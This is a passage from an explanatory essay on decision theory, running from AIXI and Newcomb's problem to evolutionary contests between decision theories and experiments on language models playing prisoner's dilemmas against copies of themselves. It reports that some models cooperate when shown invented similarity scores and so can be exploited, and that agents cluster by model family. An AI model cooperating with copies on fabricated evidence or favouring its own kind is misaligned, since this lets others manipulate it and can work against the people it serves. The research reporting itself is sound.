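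Let *w* be the total weight of the programs in which the contents depend on AIXI's action, with the rest going to programs in which they are fixed. Switching from two boxes to one gains an expected $1,000,000 × *w* and costs $1,000, so AIXI should take one box if *w* is above 0.1 per cent, a surprisingly low threshold. If AIXI has only two explanations left that fit the evidence equally well, and one is ten bits longer, the longer one has about 0.1 per cent of the weight. So if it takes an extra instruction of ten bits or more to make the contents depend on the action, AIXI would need evidence for that dependence before it should take one box.

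It is hard to see where that evidence would come from. Watching the predictor succeed with other people doesn't help much, because a program in which the boxes' contents are already fixed can reproduce those successes by simulating how she studies people. AIXI's own past games would help if it had varied its choices and the contents had matched them every time. If it had always taken both boxes and found the opaque one empty, the simpler hypothesis that the box is always empty would fit just as well. The first commenter also objected that repeated games are a different problem, because they let the agent commit itself before later predictions.

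The argument for taking both boxes seems stronger for an agent that faces the problem only once and has an ordinary knowledge of physics. An AIXI that took one box would probably do so for a bad reason, such as believing that its action changes the contents. AIXI's defender also relied on AIXI seeing inside the opaque box only after choosing. That point doesn't apply to the hitchhiker, who has already seen that the driver rescued him when he decides whether to pay.

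### Agents that include themselves in the world

AIXI models the world with a set of programs that describe everything except AIXI itself. This also limits what it can learn about others, because none of these programs can compute what another AIXI would do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that AIXI therefore lacks a grain of truth when it meets another agent of its own kind.

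Self-AIXI, proposed in 2023, also predicts its own behaviour. It values each action by assuming that it will then act as it predicts, instead of planning every later step. The proposal relied on the unproven assumption that the agent's own strategy was among those it considered. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a version for which this is true. They also found that one formula in the original paper failed to update on the action being considered, which would have made Self-AIXI "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist".

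Self-AIXI separates its beliefs about itself from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI (2025) instead uses a single model to predict both its actions and its observations. But the resulting agent is too complex to be one of its own hypotheses, so it still has no grain of truth about itself, and it fails to learn some sequences of actions and observations.

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also use a single model, in which each hypothesis describes a whole "universe", including the agent and any other agents. When an agent acts, it learns something about which universe it is in, and so about other agents that may resemble it.

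Suppose an agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other player runs the same program. If the other player runs a different program, its choice is unrelated to the agent's, and it is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The agent does not yet know which choice it will make.

| | If it learns that it cooperates | If it learns that it defects |
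|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the other cooperates** | 80% | 20% |
| **Expected payoff** | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The agent therefore cooperates. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and the other player would put the chance that the other player cooperates at 50 per cent whatever it did itself, so it would defect.

A preference for simple hypotheses encourages this kind of reasoning. A universe in which two agents share a program takes less code to describe than one in which each has its own, so it has a higher prior probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a prior of this kind, an agent's strategy always carries some information about its surroundings.

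The paper also proves that if these agents have a grain of truth, they approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's strategy is then nearly the best available according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about which agents resemble it. Cooperation between twins can be such an equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. To show that agents can have a grain of truth, the paper adapts reflective oracles and introduces an alternative, a universal predictor that can reason about programs that use it.

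This result doesn't show that CDT needs only better modelling, because the agents also follow an evidential rule. The paper notes that a causal agent could have the same beliefs about universes but would not update them on its own actions when planning. It leaves out functional decision theory, which it says is hard to formalise for a series of decisions.

The evidential rule has its own difficulty once the agent knows itself well. Even if the agent is almost certain that it will cooperate, it must still work out what defecting would imply about its twin. The paper requires the agent to give every possible history some probability, so an answer always exists. But that answer depends on hypotheses that the agent has nearly ruled out, and these might not include one in which its twin defects too.

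### What trial and error can find

Real learning programs do not consult oracles, and many do not model other agents. They try actions, record the rewards, and come to favour the actions that have brought the most reward. If such a program plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, whether it learns to take one box depends on what the predictor predicts, as *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, shows. One of the 2014 commenters thought that any simple program of this kind would learn to take one box.

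Researchers have studied learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose a self-driving car tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving may look best. Once many such cars are on the road and people know they are always careful, drivers cut them off more often. The trial measured the effect of driving carefully on a particular day, but not the effect of being known as a careful car.

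In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. If the learner takes only the opaque box with probability *x*, the predictor fills that box with probability *x*. Taking only the opaque box then yields 10*x* on average, and taking both yields 10*x* + 5.

| Chance of taking one box (*x*) | Average reward for one box | Average reward for both | Average reward for the policy |
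|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy is to take only the opaque box every time. But suppose a learner does this 99 per cent of the time and takes both boxes the other 1 per cent, as an experiment. The opaque box is usually full then too, so the learner finds that taking both earns it 5 more. As the learner shifts towards taking both, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty more often, and the learner's average reward falls from nearly 10 to 5.

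The commenter's claim holds if the predictor forecasts each choice instead. If those forecasts are accurate enough, the learner will find from its records that taking one box pays more on average, so it will learn to do that.

Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner of this type settles on a policy, and keeps exploring enough to value every action correctly, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is the best available given that others are responding to that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. They also point out that in a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players using it would be in a Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, such a learner can therefore settle only on defection. More experience will not correct this, because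 the learner's records are already accurate.

Sometimes the only ratifiable policy is also the best one. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the learner gets 10 if it avoids Death and nothing otherwise, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the learner. The best policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the city with the higher average reward so far can't settle on this policy, because it never mixes evenly. Another common type of learner chooses options with higher past rewards more often, and becomes less random over time. Bell and colleagues tested this second type on a variant in which the learner still gets 5 if Death finds it in Aleppo. It reliably learned the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as its randomness decreased slowly enough.

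This type of learner also fails to settle on a policy in some environments. Bell and colleagues constructed a game with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to use each a third of the time, but a learner that comes close to this policy tends to move away again. They proved that the learner almost surely never settles. They expect the same in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. They have not proved this, but in their experiments one type of learner kept switching between moves in longer and longer cycles.

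A learner can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by recording how well whole policies do, rather than single actions. It would then compare an average of 10 for always taking one box with 5 for always taking both, without needing to know anything more about the predictor. Bell and colleagues report that earlier studies usually found that such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Newer methods estimate a policy's value from a description of the policy. This could in principle prevent these failures, but Bell and colleagues did not know how practical these methods would be.

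## Which kinds of agent do better

A learner that scores whole policies can discover that taking one box earns more. Competition has a similar effect, because a firm or program that earns more than its rivals tends to spread, along with its way of deciding. Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) expect competition to favour FDT agents, who end up richer in the thought experiments because they pay the driver and take one box. Greene uses success as a standard of rationality. Whether FDT agents would outcompete causal ones is an empirical question, and depends on who observes them and when.

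### What competition rewards

DiGiovanni sympathises with taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but he reluctantly concluded that no clear selection pressure favours agents who do so. Even if one-boxers get more money, a causal agent that foresees such problems can commit itself to taking one box and get just as much. He also does not accept that intelligent agents will come to see that taking one box is right, since no neutral measure shows that it is.

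Soares gives an example in which agents who follow a theory like FDT seem to do better. Alice and Bob know that a market will offer them one of two trades, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. Neither can compensate the other. Agents who follow such a theory accept whichever trade comes up, so each expects to gain about $500,000. A causal agent refuses if she has already learned that she would lose $1.

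DiGiovanni answers that causal agents could commit to accepting either trade before they know which they will get. If Bob adopted his theory in advance, he has no advantage over them. If he adopts it only after seeing the offer, we need a separate reason to think that Alice's choice depends on his.

In DiGiovanni's view, competition favours agents whom others observe and then treat well, but not an agent that makes a sacrifice when nobody's treatment of it depends on that sacrifice. His example is a counterfactual mugging in which the agent had no chance to commit itself. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that hands over $100 loses the money and gets nothing in return.

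Which agents do better in this example depends on whether they share a coin. Suppose 1,000 agents who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse each play with their own coin, and the predictor reads them all accurately. The payers average about $4,950 and the refusers get nothing, even if no payer ever thought about commitment. If a single toss decides for everybody and lands tails, every payer loses $100 and the refusers do better. When agents compete on earnings, a disposition gets credit for everything it has earned, including money that arrived before the agent could have committed itself. That is why the program that rewrote itself on Tuesday could expect less from its two predictors than an agent that had always followed FDT. A causal agent does as well only if it commits itself before the predictors that affect its earnings have read it.

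Chris Leong thought it fair to say that CDT is losing the competition if causal agents often turn themselves into something close to FDT agents. DiGiovanni disagreed, but he allowed that FDT might be the simplest rule that generalises from the cases where commitment helps. If so, FDT could spread anyway, provided the cases where commitment doesn't help are rare or cause only small losses.

### When others can see what an agent wants

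Economists have studied a similar contest between preferences. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what is now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, each person does whatever best satisfies her own preferences, but her material payoff determines how many people in the next generation share those preferences. A taste for fairness or revenge spreads only if people who have it get higher material payoffs than people who don't.

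Suppose people meet at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Selfish people care only about their own payoffs. Loyal people, who make up 20 per cent of the population, would rather cooperate with another loyal person than exploit her.

| | Average for a loyal person | Average for a selfish person |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone can see preferences** | 1.4 | 1.0 |
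| **Nobody can see them, and loyal people cooperate with everyone** | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Loyalty spreads when preferences are visible, because loyal people cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. When preferences are hidden, loyal people who cooperate in the hope of meeting another loyal person die out. If they know the odds of meeting one and defect instead, they earn as much as anyone else, but their loyalty no longer affects what they do.

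In 2001 Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that selfish preferences tend to survive in large populations whose members meet at random in small groups and cannot observe each other's preferences. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) let each player observe the other's preferences with some probability. If players always observe them, only efficient behaviour can be stable, which in this game means cooperation. Stable behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, here defection, if players never observe them.

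Even a small chance of observation can upset an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose each loyal player independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing another's loyalty, and cooperates only when she notices it. Two loyal players then average 1.29 each, while everyone else gets 1. A player who cooperates gives up at most 2 and raises her partner's payoff by at least 3, so occasional cooperation leaves loyal pairs better off on average.

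This calculation assumes that nobody mistakes a selfish person for a loyal one. If selfish people can pass as loyal, loyal people do better only when people can tell the two apart reliably enough, as in Gauthier's condition. But loyal people in these models don't need a new decision theory. Like MacIntosh's agent, they cooperate because they want to, and they can work out how to do so using only causal reasoning.

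### A contest between decision theories

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, made decision theories compete in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 7 and mutual defection gave each 4. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. The population of 10,000 contained Cooperators (who always cooperate), Defectors (who stand in for CDT agents) and FDT agents. Before each one-shot game, a player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90 per cent of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal identified the opponent as another FDT agent.

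With equal numbers of each type, the expected payoff per game was 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators. After 100 games, 1 per cent of the players reproduced and 1 per cent died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1 per cent switched to a random type. Over hundreds of generations, FDT agents came to dominate.

FDT agents needed a fairly strong signal to do so. When the signal was right 60 per cent of the time or less, they saw no benefit in cooperating and behaved exactly like Defectors. They eventually took over when it was right about 65 per cent of the time. That accuracy is harder to reach than it sounds, because there were three types to tell apart. It corresponds to an odds ratio of about 8.8 for telling an FDT agent from a Defector, compared with 2.19 in the pooled experiments on students who talked before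 playing. If Topper's agents could read one another only as well as those students did, the FDT agents would always defect at these payoffs.

Topper also tried starting with a large majority of CDT agents. FDT agents took over only when he allowed mutation. Without it, the ratio stayed at around nine to one. Mutants took a type at random, so mutation alone pushed the two groups towards equal size. Topper reports that FDT agents began cooperating with one another only when the groups were about equal. This run therefore doesn't show that a small group of FDT agents can displace a CDT majority by earning more.

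Topper's second game was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which could hold 1,000 and 10,000, and a predictor that was right 99 per cent of the time. An FDT agent expects 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100, so FDT agents quickly took over, even when the population began entirely CDT. Topper then chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random. FDT agents quickly took over in three of six runs, and the lowest predictor accuracy among those three was 69 per cent.

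In the last game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to get as close as possible to two-thirds of the average. Some players pick at random. FDT agents assume that all other FDT agents will pick the same number they do, but Topper's CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average. With equal numbers of each type, CDT agents pick 23.68 and FDT agents pick 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. The population settled at 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT.

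A causal agent need not make this mistake. She can expect other causal agents to be as well informed as she is, while still believing that her guess has no effect on theirs. If both groups reasoned this way, they would all guess 20 and hit the target. Topper acknowledges that his CDT agents are rather shallow here. They lose because they model one another poorly, and the 2014 reply to Soares included a proposal to correct this fault.

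The other two results depend on different features of the set-up. CDT agents cannot commit themselves before others read them, nobody can fake a signal, and FDT agents know that they share a decision function because Topper built them that way. A player who cooperated on the same signal out of loyalty or habit would have earned the same 6.8. The simulation confirms that being a recognisable conditional cooperator is an advantage, but not that FDT is the only way to become one. Topper's best reply is that a causal agent usually has to spend something on commitment to gain the trust that an FDT agent gets without it. If a traveller must spend $200 on a binding contract, for example, he ends up $200 behind an FDT agent whom the driver can read equally well.

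Topper thinks that modelling an opponent's decision function is very much like judging her by reputation. People use an agent's past conduct to infer how she decides, while someone who can read her face or her code has some access to the decision process itself and may need no history. A plan to defect can therefore make her partner trust her less in the same round, which Topper calls "an instantaneous reputational cost". The comparison explains why the two kinds of judgement feel alike, but a causal agent counts only the trust she will lose by acting, not the trust she has already lost.

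### Language models that meet their copies

Copies and readable records are common among AI agents. Many of these agents run on the same language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Copies of a model share its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, and that both were independently trying to maximise their own points. They sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

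| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose from 0 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from never to always, becoming complete at between 60 and 80 per cent similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70 per cent when similarity was 80 per cent, then fell to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stayed at zero throughout |
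| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

Many of the models treated the similarity score *b* as the chance that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that the other agent would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*b* and mutual defection is worth 1, so the model should cooperate when *b* is above 50 per cent. When Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 extra points if the other cooperated, mutual cooperation was worth 5 and the threshold fell to 20 per cent. Models that responded to similarity then started cooperating at lower scores.

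Their written reasoning appealed mainly to self-interest and seldom to the total payoff. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent's choice as outside its control, as a causal agent would, and defected even when told that the two agents were 100 per cent similar. Models given the same description of the game therefore disagree, much as philosophers do.

The models were much less careful about where the score came from. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the prompt said the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. An agent like that is easy to exploit, because anyone can invent a high score to get its cooperation. Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores from how often pairs of models gave the same answers on existing tests. The same models earned an average payoff of 1.73 with scores from a test of moral reasoning and 1.02 with scores from a very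 hard academic exam, so the choice of test decided whether they cooperated.

Agents can also judge similarity for themselves. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on foundation models consistently settle on cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally. Each agent infers whether its partner behaves as it does, then treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use the same evidential reasoning.

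Being alike can help agents in some tasks and hinder them in others. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that some models gain from knowing they face a copy in games that reward making the same choice. When the players need to choose differently, as when two delivery robots must take different doors, copies tend to obstruct each other. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, placed nine to 25 agents from up to five model families in cooperative tasks. When agents could see which family the others came from, they split into groups with the same label, though the tasks did not reward this, and used 55 per cent more tokens, the units of text that models process, to reach a decision.

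### Records and gossip

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reputation makes language models cooperate. Six models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. In the repeated games, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and players could see what had happened in the previous three rounds. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from zero if everyone defects to 100 if everyone cooperates.

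| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record | 32% |
| New partner each round, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 23% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| A mediator plays for those who ask it to | 70% |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these arrangements except the one-shot game can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, so they were surprised that reputation had such a weak effect. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. A good reputation therefore helped less than the theory of indirect reciprocity would suggest, and a causal agent with an accurate model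 of this population would have less reason to protect one. More information about third parties made the results worse, perhaps because the models handled long histories badly.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. In one-shot games, the share of the possible gain that the models achieved fell from 7 to 2 per cent as the more cooperative models disappeared. It rose from 59 to 99 per cent when models played the same partner each round, and reached about 100 per cent with mediators or contracts. The same six models competed in each case, so selection favoured cooperation only when others could respond to it or hold a player to an agreement. The researchers could not run this test for reputation, because a player's score in that setting depends on the whole changing group of partners.

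Reputation may work better when agents tell one another what they think of someone's conduct. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies self-interested language-model agents that exchange open-ended gossip, which can report that an agent refused to help and explain why. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this gossip can sustain cooperation when each agent reads the others' messages before acting.

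An earlier experiment had found large differences between models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a repeated donor game, a standard test of indirect reciprocity. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the most successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. The design could not separate the effect of selection from any tendency of the models to write more generous or less generous strategies each time they were asked.

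### What models endorse and what training rewards

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomblike problems and found that more capable models were more likely to take one box. According to Epoch AI, the current version has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes. Kundu and colleagues note that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it again found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

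*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* tested models from early 2026 and reports that they take one box in Newcomb's problem but smoke when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. These answers fit FDT, and also EDT if the tickle defence applies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. The models' training data probably includes many discussions of these problems, so their answers may reflect what is popular in that writing. The answers are weak evidence about how the models would act and no evidence that FDT agents do better.

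The same post describes training Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and the training program graded each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15. The program then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

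Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are "cooperate" and four are "defect". Each "cooperate" scores 0.47 on average, and each "defect" scores 1.6. Training encourages defection because 1.6 is above the group's average of 0.75. This happens whenever the answers are mixed, and it continues until all 16 are "defect" and score 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had been "cooperate". DiGiovanni cited Bell and colleagues' learners as a sign that some training methods select for causal behaviour, and this method does too.

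The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general. In 1,000 samples, it became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT's recommendation to CDT's, and two moved the other way. In 20 attempts before training, it never said that cooperating with a twin was irrational, and afterwards it said so 18 times.

The experimenters designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their models on games exactly like these. Ordinary training with several agents might push towards CDT much more weakly, and other training might easily reverse the effect. Whether training favours CDT also depends on what competes. If two versions of Kimi each played only against their own copies, and developers kept whichever version earned more, they would keep the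 cooperative version, which would earn 1 point in every game while the other earned 0.
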